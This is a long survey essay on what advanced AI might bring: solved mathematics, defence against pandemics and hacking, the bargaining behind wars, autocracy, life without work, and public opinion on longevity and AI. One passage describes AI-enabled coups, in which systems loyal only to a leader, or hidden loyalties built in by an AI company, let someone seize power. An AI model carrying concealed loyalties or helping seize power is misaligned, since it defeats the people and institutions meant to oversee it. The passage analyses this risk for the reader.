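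The comparison works well against a ban on AI in areas with practical uses. It is weaker for much of pure mathematics, because a patient benefits from a cure without understanding it, whereas settling the Unique Games Conjecture would not cure anyone. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. He still opposes reserving problems for humans. He argues that this would serve mathematicians' careers rather than the public, and that nobody could enforce it once any subscriber to an AI service could solve the problems.

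Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, accepts that proofs have lost value, much as gold would if someone invented alchemy. He argues that theorems matter because people decide they do, and that mathematicians should now decide openly what is worth studying. His practical reason to keep training people in mathematics, even if machines do all the engineering, is that a society in which everyone has to accept what machines produce can't govern the machines.

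### Protection from other dangers

Bostrom claims that aligned superintelligence, which does what people intend, would make humanity safer from dangers other than AI. It could predict the effects of major decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. He compares this with a world where the risk of extinction is already rising as other technologies become more powerful.

For pandemics, much of the benefit would come from speed. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month, so detecting it a month earlier would mean a thousandth as many cases to contain. Designing a vaccine faster would help less. Moderna settled on its COVID vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, then spent most of the year on testing and manufacturing.

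In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would destroy humanity's potential within a century, compared with one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in 10,000 for natural pandemics. These are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, protection would have to come mostly from stopping people who make diseases deliberately. AI that can design a vaccine can also help design a virus, so the benefit depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

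Computer security offers an early test, because attackers and defenders already use AI. Saxe (2026), in *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They're just not evenly distributed*, counts newly published flaws that let a stranger break into a business system over the internet without a password. There were about 126 a quarter in 2025 and 617 in the third quarter of 2026. Finding more flaws helps if defenders fix them before attackers use them. Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple have mostly managed this by spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while slower organisations have left openings for criminals and spies. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that the number of flaws attackers exploit is growing much more slowly than the number of known flaws.

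These results are encouraging, but software is easier to defend than people. A company can patch a million computers overnight, whereas vaccinating a million people requires factories, nurses and people's consent.

### Whether better advice would prevent wars

War destroys things that both sides want, so both should usually prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes fail to reach one. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. But if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60, and no split can give both that much. A superintelligent adviser could prevent this war by giving the two governments the same accurate forecast,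 if both trusted it.

Good forecasts don't help when power is shifting quickly. Suppose both countries know that one of them will have much better AI next year and a 90% chance of winning a war. The other could then expect to gain nothing by fighting, since its 10% chance of winning the land would be worth 10 and fighting costs 10, so it would have to accept almost any terms. If it attacks now, it can expect 40. It has a reason to wait only if its rival can make a promise that the rival can't later break. AI could help by monitoring treaties, but a rapid and uneven spread of AI would also create more of these situations.

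### Democracies, autocrats and small groups

Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies will build powerful AI first, partly by keeping advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would deter attacks with its military lead and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, until even its opponents were better off joining than competing. Within democracies, he thinks AI could make courts more impartial and help citizens find common ground and get the public services they are entitled to.

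Some evidence suggests that AI can help citizens agree. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and his colleagues reported experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, in which an AI system read the opinions of a small group and drafted a statement intended to win the support of all its members. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This advantage is modest, and nobody in the experiments was trying to use the system to manipulate people.

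Amodei believes that AI by nature favours health, but he concedes that it doesn't favour democracy and peace in the same way. Autocrats depend on propaganda and surveillance, and AI improves both. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and his colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their areas, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

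AI could also free rulers from needing other people's cooperation. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. The head of an AI company might gain similar power by building hidden loyalties into systems that the government then buys.

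Making AI do what its makers intended does not protect against this, because such an AI would obey a dictator as readily as it would obey a parliament. For the hopeful case to come true, developers would have to build systems that refuse to help anyone seize power, including themselves. Outsiders would have to be able to inspect those systems, which requires the kind of trained people Braverman wants to keep. Defences against hackers and new diseases would have to reach poor countries and small hospitals as well as rich companies.

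The democracies would also have to gain their lead without frightening a rival into attacking first, and then share what they gained. The nearest precedent is discouraging. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1946 it offered to give them up to an international agency once other countries accepted inspections and agreed not to build their own. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb three years later. A lead in AI might last longer than four years if AI speeds up the leader's own research. That would give democracies more time to make an offer their rivals could accept, but they would also have less need for a deal.

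## Freedom from work, and what people would do with it

### The promise since 1930

If governments shared the gains from AI widely, people could stop working for a living. The best-known version of this promise comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years. They would share the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks, mainly because they would be discontented with nothing to do. The arithmetic is plausible, since people who cut a 48-hour week to 15 hours while output per hour rises eightfold would still earn two and a half times as much.

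Keynes was right about wealth, since income per person in Britain is already more than four times what it was in 1930. But people work only about a quarter less, by Bostrom's rough estimate in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024). He thinks they spent most of the gains on consumption, much of it on positional goods. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* puts more weight on inequality, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Inequality can't be the whole explanation, since many well-paid people work very long weeks even though they can most easily afford short ones.

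Advanced AI could bring the leisure that economic growth alone did not. Bostrom points out that people might always want more money, but they still won't keep working if machines do every job better and more cheaply. Good expected this in 1959. Today the historian Rutger Bregman hopes for a fifteen-hour week and a universal basic income, which the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Can AI Lead Us to the Good Life?* (2025) describes as increasingly possible with AI. Many people who use AI also want it to give them more free time.

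Keynes dreaded the age of leisure. He called the idle rich of his day an "advance guard" for everyone else, and thought most of them had "failed disastrously" to find a good way to live because they had no duties or ties. He expected people to do better with practice.

A job provides an income, fills much of the week and makes people feel needed. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that income is the easy part to replace, at least in theory. A government could pay a nurse her old salary after a machine replaced her, and she could fill her days with gardening, but she would no longer have patients who depended on her.

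### What happens when people stop working

The classic study of unemployment took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel arrived with a team in 1931, when about three quarters of the village's 478 families had nobody in work. People had far more time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them. When the researchers watched people walk down the main street, about two thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with about one in six of the women, who still had households to run.

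Marienthal's families were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money. Panel studies, which follow the same people for years, can separate them better. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) tracked working-age men in West Germany through the 1980s and found that unemployment lowered their life satisfaction far more than the drop in income could explain.

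Empty days don't seem to be the main reason unemployment makes people unhappy. In 2010, Andreas Knabe and his colleagues asked Germans with and without jobs to reconstruct the previous day hour by hour. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives, but they enjoyed their day about as much as workers did, because they spent the hours when others were at work on things they liked better than working. Clemens Hetschko, Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no more to do than before. The life satisfaction of people who retired from a job hardly changed. The likeliest explanation is that others expect a 60-year-old to have a job, but not a pensioner. If so, much of the misery of unemployment would disappear in a society where nobody had a job.

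A little work may also be enough to protect mental health. In a survey of more than 70,000 British adults, Daiga Kamerāde and her colleagues (2019) found that people who moved from no paid work into a job of up to eight hours a week had about a 30% lower risk of mental health problems. Working longer brought no clear further benefit. Healthier people may find it easier to get such jobs, which would exaggerate the benefit, but the result suggests that Keynes's fifteen hours could be more than people need.

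Unlike the unemployed, lottery winners gain money and can keep their jobs. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, comparing winners with similar players who had won less or nothing. Chance decided who won, so the comparison is close to an experiment. Each extra $100,000 raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the gain showed no sign of fading after a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. In an earlier study of Swedish winners, the same three economists and Matthew Notowidigdo found that annual earnings fell by only roughly $1,100 for each $100,000 won.

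Poorer people who receive a regular income behave in much the same way. In the OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois, people who got $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. The payments lasted only three years, so the trial is weak evidence of what people would do with a permanent income.

Retirement removes work without the stigma of unemployment, and its effects on health are mixed. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018) found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% just after they turn 62, the age when Americans can first claim a Social Security pension and about a third do. In the Netherlands, the government temporarily let some older civil servants retire early, and Hans Bloemen, Stefan Hochguertel and Jochem Zweerink (2017) found that doing so made the men about 2.6 percentage points less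 likely to die within five years. The effect may depend on what the job was like and what replaces it. Many people replace work with television, and Americans over 65 watch more than four hours a day on average.

Research on AI and meaning has mostly covered people who still work. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 3,562 people, some of whom used a chatbot for a professional writing or brainstorming task. The chatbot improved their work, but when they then did a different task without it, their interest in what they were doing fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%. Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) compared German workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI between 2000 and 2020. They found little sign of harm to well-being or mental health, but their data end before chatbots became common. The mathematicians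 whose open problems AI solved in October 2026 are perhaps a better test. They kept their salaries and free time, but some were distressed because they had lost the chance to contribute something new.

### Why none of these groups resembles a world without jobs

| Group | Income | Do most people their age work? | Can they still do something useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Falls | Yes | Yes, though employers turn them down |
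| Lottery winners | Rises | Yes | Yes, including their old job |
| Retired people | Usually falls, but is secure | No | Yes, such as caring for grandchildren |
| Everyone, if machines do all the jobs | Depends on who owns the machines | No | Perhaps not |

Unemployed people are probably worse off than people in a world without jobs would be, because they suffer from poverty and shame that such a world could avoid. Lottery winners who stop working have an easier adjustment, since they still live among people with jobs and can return to work if bored. Retired people are the closest comparison, but they can take pride in decades of work, which a 20-year-old who had never had a job could not do. Nobody has yet studied a whole society that lived well without needing any of its members' labour.

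### Income can disappear before leisure arrives

Shorter hours and fewer jobs are two ways of using the same saving in labour. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours a week and AI takes over 5% of what they do. They could each work 38 hours. If their employer instead stops replacing people who leave until 95 remain, those 95 still work 40 hours, and five people who would have had jobs there do not.

The United States may be following the second course. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs*, a November 2026 Axios article about their report. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. The report describes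 AI only as a possible cause, and the estimate depends on whether the pre-pandemic trend would have continued.

People who never get a first job are easy to overlook. In the United States, they usually can't claim unemployment insurance because they have no past wages to base it on. They have plenty of free time, but like the unemployed men of Marienthal, they didn't choose it. Keynes considered such "technological unemployment" a temporary problem of adjustment, but even if he was right, it could last for most of somebody's twenties.

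### When no effort serves a practical purpose

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would happen if people with secure incomes and no jobs had nothing useful left to do. In a post-work world, machines do all the paid jobs, but a person could still run to keep fit, study Italian or bring up a child. In what he calls a "post-instrumental" world, nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024) explains in his review that tiny robots could exercise people's muscles while they slept, and AI could edit Italian into their brains.

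Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a better leisure culture could deal with it. Schools would prepare children to enjoy conversation, nature, art and sport, instead of training them to be useful. He calls the wider loss "deep redundancy", which is harder to solve but also further away. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom explains that a machine that taught someone Italian by editing her brain directly would have to read the connections between her brain cells, perhaps trillions of them, work out what they encode, and rewrite some of them without damaging the rest. Until machines can do that, people who want to understand something will still have to study it, even if machines understand it better.

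Child care might become redundant too. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents might be "slightly harming" their child whenever they did some "DIY parenting". On this view, a father might slightly harm his seven-year-old daughter by cooking for her, comforting her or teaching her to read if a machine could do it better. Bostrom has five replies to people who think a life without such tasks would be empty.

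He begins with pleasure, which he thinks might be the most important single good. People dismiss it too quickly because they picture drug addicts. Technology could make the father feel, all day, the joy he felt when his daughter was born, while the machine brought her up. This would cure boredom, but many parents would still refuse it, because they want their child to do well and to have some part in that, and the joy is only a response to those things.

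Bostrom then adds rich experience, such as understanding a truth or contemplating something beautiful. The father could notice far more about his daughter than parents do now, and enjoy each step as she learns to think. This is a better answer than pleasure alone, because a machine can't appreciate her for him. Grandparents who live far away already get much of their happiness from a grandchild this way, but it would leave the father watching his daughter's life without taking part in it.

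Activity for its own sake gives the father something to do. He can play football with his daughter in the park because they both enjoy it, without trying to improve her fitness or character. The machine might be a better playmate, so she could still lose a little by spending the hour with him. Children today already lose out in this small way when their parents teach them to swim even if a professional instructor would do it better, and few people think this wrongs the child.

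Artificial purposes work less well. A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole using only a club, and this restriction makes golf worth playing. The father could likewise set himself the goal of teaching his daughter to read without any help from AI. Unlike the golfer's restriction, which is harmless, his would also affect his daughter, who never agreed to it and might mind a great deal.

Social and cultural ties are the most convincing reply. If the daughter wants her father in particular to read to her, no machine can satisfy that wish, however well it reads. The same is true of a wedding speech, and a family tradition would not continue if robots performed it. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom adds that continuing an existing relationship has some value in itself. If a perfect copy secretly replaced the father, something would be lost even if his daughter never noticed.

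This reply depends on what children come to want. A girl raised by a machine from birth might ask for the machine. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that disapproval of artificial companions might prove to be a prejudice of older generations. Raising a child for 18 years would also take up just over 1% of a 1,400-year life, though a daughter may want to see her father long after she has grown up.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* treats Bostrom's replies as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Bliss satisfies some, but others want to make a difference to somebody. For them, Bostrom suggests that one person could adopt a wish that another do something, such as climb a mountain, which gives the other a real reason to do it. The reviewer finds this gimmicky. That seems fair when people invent the wish to create the purpose, but not in the case of the daughter's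 wish for her father, which she has anyway.

Some philosophers would still say that the father's life had lost meaning. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton explains it, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and the father may no longer produce anything. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a good person who loves and appreciates what is good. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this view against its rivals nor shows how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Bayesian Investor's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) raises the possibility that the need for purpose reflects one culture's values. The German retirement study gives this some support, since people's satisfaction with an idle life changed when what was expected of them changed.

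### Games, or challenges that matter

The Irish philosopher John Danaher thinks people should welcome the end of work. His paper *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* argues that the system of employment gives employers arbitrary power, makes jobs insecure and takes over people's free time, even if many workers are happy. He compares it to a collective action problem, in which choices that are sensible for each person make everyone worse off. For example, a worker who answers emails at night may win a promotion, but if all her colleagues do the same, they all lose their evenings without gaining an advantage.

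Danaher sees a paradox in his own position. Machines good enough to abolish bad jobs would probably also take over science and the relief of poverty, which give people some of their strongest sources of purpose. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) considers two responses. People could merge with machines and stay useful (the Cyborg Utopia) or retreat into games and virtual worlds (the Virtual Utopia). He prefers the Virtual Utopia. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of the book, he thinks cyborgs would probably keep the miseries of employment and become more dependent on machines.

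Danaher borrows his idea of a game from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued in his dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in a perfect world would do nothing but play. In Suits's account, players pursue a goal under rules that forbid the most efficient methods, and they accept the rules so that they can play. Danaher adds that a game has to be trivial, meaning winning serves no larger purpose, though the skills and friendships people develop through it can still be real. He thinks a life of games would suit craftspeople especially well, because they could care about doing good work without worrying whether it would sell.

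Danaher's *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life* points to actors and sports stars, who spend their lives in invented settings and seem to live meaningfully. They are a doubtful model for life without work, because they have paying audiences and many support families. Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), discusses another objection, by Christopher Yorke, that Suits's utopia is unintelligible because nobody has explained what kinds of games people without any needs would play. Suits had doubts too. At the end of his dialogue, the Grasshopper fears that people would decide a life of games was not worth living and persuade themselves that their games were useful work.

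Astral Codex Ten expresses doubt that even sport would survive. If scientists could use a weightlifter's genes and training to predict exactly how much they could lift, a weightlifting contest would have no suspense. Chess and Go are more encouraging examples, because people still can't predict which of two human players will win.

Yudkowsky wanted a future with less play in Danaher's sense and more at stake. In his Fun Theory, a series of essays that he summed up in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), he recommended replacing drudgery with better challenges instead of abolishing effort. He thought people should be able to do things by their own strength, and that what they do should have lasting consequences. One excellent video game after another "does not make a life story". He also argued that offering people a way around a challenge makes it feel less real, even if they never take it. This is an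 objection to artificial purposes, since the father who teaches reading himself always knows that he could use the machine.

Mountaineers are a partial counterexample. A rich climber can often hire a helicopter to fly over the hard parts, yet people still climb and admire others who do. But a climber in trouble may die, whereas rescue would always be available in Bostrom's world. Astral Codex Ten therefore favors Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the helpful machines don't operate. Someone would have to decide whether to rescue a dying climber in such a zone who changes their mind.

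In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky applied his theory to the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its citizens are healthy and rich, and vastly superior machines called Minds run everything. The humans join missions to help other civilisations, but Yudkowsky thought this couldn't give their lives meaning, because a Mind could do the job better "in a flash". He proposed either changing human emotions so that people don't mind being unnecessary, or keeping superior minds out of the activities that people care about. He preferred to leave humans as the main characters and let them become more intelligent gradually. A reader replied that somebody would want to become a Mind at once, and that this one person could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary.

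Yudkowsky thought suffering should end as fast as possible, even if that left people with no victims to rescue, and that meaning has to come from elsewhere, such as friendship or a common project. For the father, this suggests that the machine would treat his daughter's meningitis and leave him to teach her to read. She would probably read a little less well as a result, so some of the harm from giving her father something to do would fall on her.

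## What people say they want

Bostrom, Danaher and Yudkowsky disagree about what sort of life people should hope for, but none of them surveyed people about it. Other researchers have asked large numbers of people what they want from AI, from life and from an ideal world. Few of their questions describe anything like a Singularity, and small changes in wording can change the answers a lot.

### How much of a good thing

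People who promise health, happiness and long life usually assume that everyone wants as much of them as possible. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with two surveys in *How much is enough in a perfect world?* The first covered 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and the second covered more than 6,000 in 27 nations, of whom 5,650 passed an attention check. Respondents chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 0 meant "only sadness, no happiness ever" and 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever".

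Average ideals were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten chose it for happiness. Most people apparently want to keep some sadness, which conflicts with Pearce's plan to make everyone's worst day as good as their best day is now. But they may have been picturing someone who couldn't grieve for a dead child, which Pearce's gradients are meant to avoid.

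Some people avoid the ends of a scale whatever the question is, but many respondents also set limits when there was no scale. They could write down any IQ they liked, and after the researchers capped the few answers above 228, the average in the first survey was about 123, a score that about 7% of people already reach. IQ scores compare people with each other, with the average set at 100, so they wouldn't change if everyone's intelligence rose equally. Some respondents may have wanted to be cleverer than most of the people they know, so their answers don't necessarily show that they want only slightly more intelligence.

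The researchers expected more modest ideals in places where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism has been the main influence, because these traditions tend to treat good and bad as inseparable and always changing. The average ideal was lower in these places, at 74 compared with 80 elsewhere in the first survey, and 72 compared with 78 in the second. But culture explained only about 3 to 4% of the variation between people, and Chinese respondents in the second survey had higher ideals than French or German ones. When people described an ideal society instead of an ideal life for themselves, the researchers found no reliable difference overall.

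### How long people want to live

Hornsey and his colleagues also asked people how long they would choose to live. In the first survey, the median answer was 90 if they aged normally. If they could take "a magic pill of eternal youth", it was 120, and 29.3% wanted to live forever. The cultural gap was larger here, with a median of 100 for eternal youth in the places influenced by Asian traditions and 150 elsewhere. Both medians were unchanged in the second survey.

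The medians for single countries are less reliable. The median lifespan Peruvians wanted, if they could stay young forever, was 150 years in the first survey and 500 in the second. When many people choose an ordinary lifespan and many others choose forever, a few changed answers can move the median by centuries.

Americans give similar answers when nobody mentions youth. In a September 2025 survey of 8,750 adults, Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) found that men wanted to reach 93 on average and women 88. Black Americans gave the highest average, 95, although they have a shorter life expectancy than white, Hispanic or Asian Americans. The detailed results show a median of 90, with 5% wanting to live past 120 (Pew Research Center, 2025). An earlier Pew survey also found a median of 90, and 56% of Americans in that survey said they would not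 want a treatment that let them live to 120 (BenefitsPRO, 2013).

The 2025 question left people to imagine their own old age, and many probably imagined a frail one. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, found that far more people want a very long life if they are guaranteed good health. According to *Bridging expectations and science*, a review of longevity treatments, 65.3% of their respondents preferred to live only to 85 when good health was not guaranteed. With lasting physical and mental health guaranteed, 79.7% wanted to live past 120 and 53.1% wanted to live indefinitely.

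Nationality may partly explain why Hornsey and his colleagues found much less enthusiasm. Given eternal youth, their American respondents wanted to live a median of 150 years in the first survey and 250 in the second, well above the figure for all countries combined.

*How Long Would You Like to Live?* describes a 2018 internet survey of 1,500 Japanese people, who wanted to live to 77 on average, even though life expectancy in Japan was already 81 for men and 87 for women. People who wanted shorter lives tended to worry more about money, illness, losing their independence and being alone. If AI removed most of these worries, many of the same people might want to live longer, so low answers are poor evidence that people would refuse what advocates of life extension offer.

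A promise of health wouldn't persuade everyone to want a longer life. Even with eternal youth, about 70% of the people in Hornsey's first survey chose a limit on their lifespan. They may have thought about boredom or about outliving their friends, but the survey had no question about their reasons. Old age is far off for most students, but *To Live or Die* cites a survey of 715 students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia in which only 25.8% wanted to reach 100 and 21.2% wanted to die before 80.

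People may also judge long lives differently when they think about a whole population. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a survey in which 198 British people chose between possible future worlds. Between two million people who live to 100 and 64 million who live to 75, 69% preferred the smaller population, though the larger one would have 24 times as many years of life in total. At about 150 years, respondents began to favour more people over even longer lives. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that many people value an extra 25 years of life and see much less value in an extra century.

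### Hopes for AI

Curing disease is the most popular hope for AI among Americans. For the first survey in its Public Record series, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents picked their three main hopes from a list of 17. 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Technological progress and making life easier in general tied at 23%. Random picks would have given each hope about 18%, so only the first two were far ahead of chance. Therapy and reducing loneliness came last.

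Anthropic got a very different ranking when it interviewed its own customers. In December 2025 it invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers 80,508 of these interviews, from 159 countries. The main question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted each person's answer into one category.

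| What people most wanted | Share | Typical wish |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Hand over routine tasks and do better work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Grow as a person, or feel better |
| Life management | 13.5% | Get help with schedules and chores |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Spend more time with family or on hobbies |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Escape money worries |
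| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Solve problems such as disease and poverty |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Start or expand a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Master new subjects |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Make games, music or books |

When asked what they would do with a magic wand, most people wanted help with the life they already had rather than something like eternal youth or the end of war.

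Both sets of answers show mixed feelings about freedom from work. Many of the people Anthropic interviewed wanted more time and financial security, which life without a job could provide. But nearly a fifth mainly wanted to do their jobs better, and in the Public Record survey, 64% of Americans worried that AI would take jobs away. Job loss was the most common fear in every state. People seem to want the income and free time that advocates promise, but without having to lose their jobs first.

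### Why the two rankings differ

Part of the difference comes from how the answers were counted. Each person in the Public Record survey chose three hopes, while each interview was assigned to only one category. If curing disease were everyone's second-greatest wish, it would score 100% in the survey and 0% in the interviews. So the 48% and 9.4% figures don't show that the American public cares five times as much about big problems as Claude's users do.

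A list also reminds people of things they might not have thought of. Someone who reads "curing diseases" will probably agree that it matters a great deal, but someone asked an open question has to come up with an answer, and many think first of what they did that day. Anthropic's interviewer reduced this problem by asking what people hoped their wish would make possible. Many who had first mentioned productivity then said they really wanted more time with their families. One office worker in Colombia was pleased that AI had left them time to cook with their mother on a Tuesday. Without these follow-up questions, professional excellence would probably have had an even bigger lead.

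The magic-wand question also ended with "for you", so a healthy 30-year-old might not mention a cure for cancer, even if they think it would be the best thing AI could do for the world. Many of the 9.4% who wanted to transform society hoped for better medicine, often because they or someone close to them had been ill. A Polish software engineer wanted a cure for a daughter's neural disorder, which is both a personal and a social wish.

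Economists would expect people's wants to depend on what they already have. For *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues had 896 people rate their own lives on 126 aspects, such as health and financial security. The respondents then made more than half a million choices between small changes, such as a few extra points of family happiness or of respect for their traditions. Family, money and health mattered most. People's current rating of an aspect helped predict how much they valued improving it. In an earlier version of the study, with 3,358 people, Benjamin and colleagues found that older people valued improving their physical health more, probably because they were less healthy.

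In that earlier version, a one-point improvement in the health of one's children was worth 67 times as much as one in the average aspect. Being satisfied with one's life was worth only about twice the average, and signs of status ranked in the bottom tenth. That is hard to reconcile with how much relative income seemed to matter in the Harvard survey. Some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit they care about status. The economists found that people did favour aspects that sound respectable, but this explained only 15% of the differences in value between aspects.

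In the interviews, people's wishes varied by region. People in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia were especially likely to want help starting businesses, often because they had no access to investors. Learning was the main wish of 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. Help with managing life was most popular in rich Western countries. In East Asia, 15% wanted financial independence, the highest share of any region, and many connected it with a duty to support their parents.

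Claude's users are also an unusual group. They had already found AI useful, and those who spent an evening discussing it were probably keener than most. In the Public Record survey, only about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. Among people who used AI daily at work, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used AI. So the interviews are a good guide to how enthusiasts use today's AI, but a much weaker guide to what everyone would want from superintelligence.

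### Useful AI and superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has asked people directly about superintelligence. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) published answers from 14,866 people who chose to take an online survey connected with his book *Life 3.0*. They said whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, what a future civilisation should strive for and whether life should spread through space. They also chose between twelve possible futures from the book. In one, a "benevolent dictator" AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people there are glad of it. In another, an "egalitarian utopia", people live peacefully with a guaranteed income and without private property.

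Asking people to choose between whole futures is more realistic than asking them to tick benefits on a list, because someone who wants an end to disease may reject a future in which a dictator provides it. But people who volunteer for a survey about superintelligence are likely to have strong opinions about it, so even with 14,866 volunteers, the survey can't be used to estimate what share of the public would accept that future.

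Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of the institute's later poll, which used a weighted sample of 2,000 American adults. Respondents first read a description of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals across many tasks. They said whether each possible benefit was a good reason to develop it, then did the same for "superhuman" AI, the poll's term for superintelligence.

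| Possible benefit | AI in question | Share calling it a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | Expert-level | 83% |
| Education and healthcare for all | Expert-level | 75% |
| Faster economic growth | Expert-level | 70% |
| Solving all major scientific challenges | Superhuman | 67% |
| Abundance and an end to scarcity | Superhuman | 66% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | Superhuman | 58% |
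| Exploring and settling space | Superhuman | 56% |
| Expanding human abilities and consciousness | Superhuman | 53% |

Curing diseases with expert-level AI won 25 percentage points more support than ending disease, ageing and death with superhuman AI. The poll suggests that people were put off mainly by the larger promise rather than by suspicion of superhuman AI. Respondents judged one benefit, competing with other countries, for both kinds of AI, and 60% supported it for expert-level AI and 59% for superhuman AI, though this is only one item.

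People can see a benefit as a good reason to build something and still not want it built yet. In the same poll, 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until developers can show that it is safe and controllable, or should never exist, including 30% who chose never. According to Fortune (2025), only 5% supported the existing, unregulated development of advanced AI. And 66% said the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, about the same share as liked the idea of abundance. Advocates who describe a successful Singularity assume that this danger has been avoided, but the respondents had no reason to assume that.

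Curing disease came first in both Anthropic's and the Future of Life Institute's surveys of the American public. Anthropic sells AI, while the Future of Life Institute published its poll alongside an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Because the two sponsors have different interests, their agreement suggests that the finding is unlikely to be a product of either one's bias.

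### When a wish has a price

People can tell a pollster that something is important without giving anything up, so in early 2026 the nonprofit Fathom tried to make its questions harder. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 2,036 Americans first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then rated them again with downsides attached, and finally had to choose between principles that conflict.

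Child safety came first, with 90% of respondents calling it very important. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 87% considered it important to hold companies accountable for harm "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% supported checking that AI systems meet agreed standards even if this slowed innovation. Neither trade-off would affect most respondents much, since companies would bear the liability and few people would notice slower innovation in their own lives.

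A large majority of respondents (83%) wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people, until its risks are better understood. But they split 49% to 41% between coordinating with other countries and keeping full American control. Axios reports that support for international cooperation dropped from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to give up some control. Amodei's hope that democracies will build powerful AI first and then share the benefits faces a similar problem, because voters may like building it first much more than sharing the benefits.

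Sharing AI's benefits within the country was popular, but most people didn't feel strongly about it. While 71% supported a public fund to share wealth from AI, only 36% said it was very important for the government to build public AI infrastructure, and 40% said the same of cheaper AI for schools and nonprofits. Fathom's *AI Governance* calls this support "wide but shallow". That weak support is a bad sign for the promise of abundance, because abundance depends heavily on who owns the machines.

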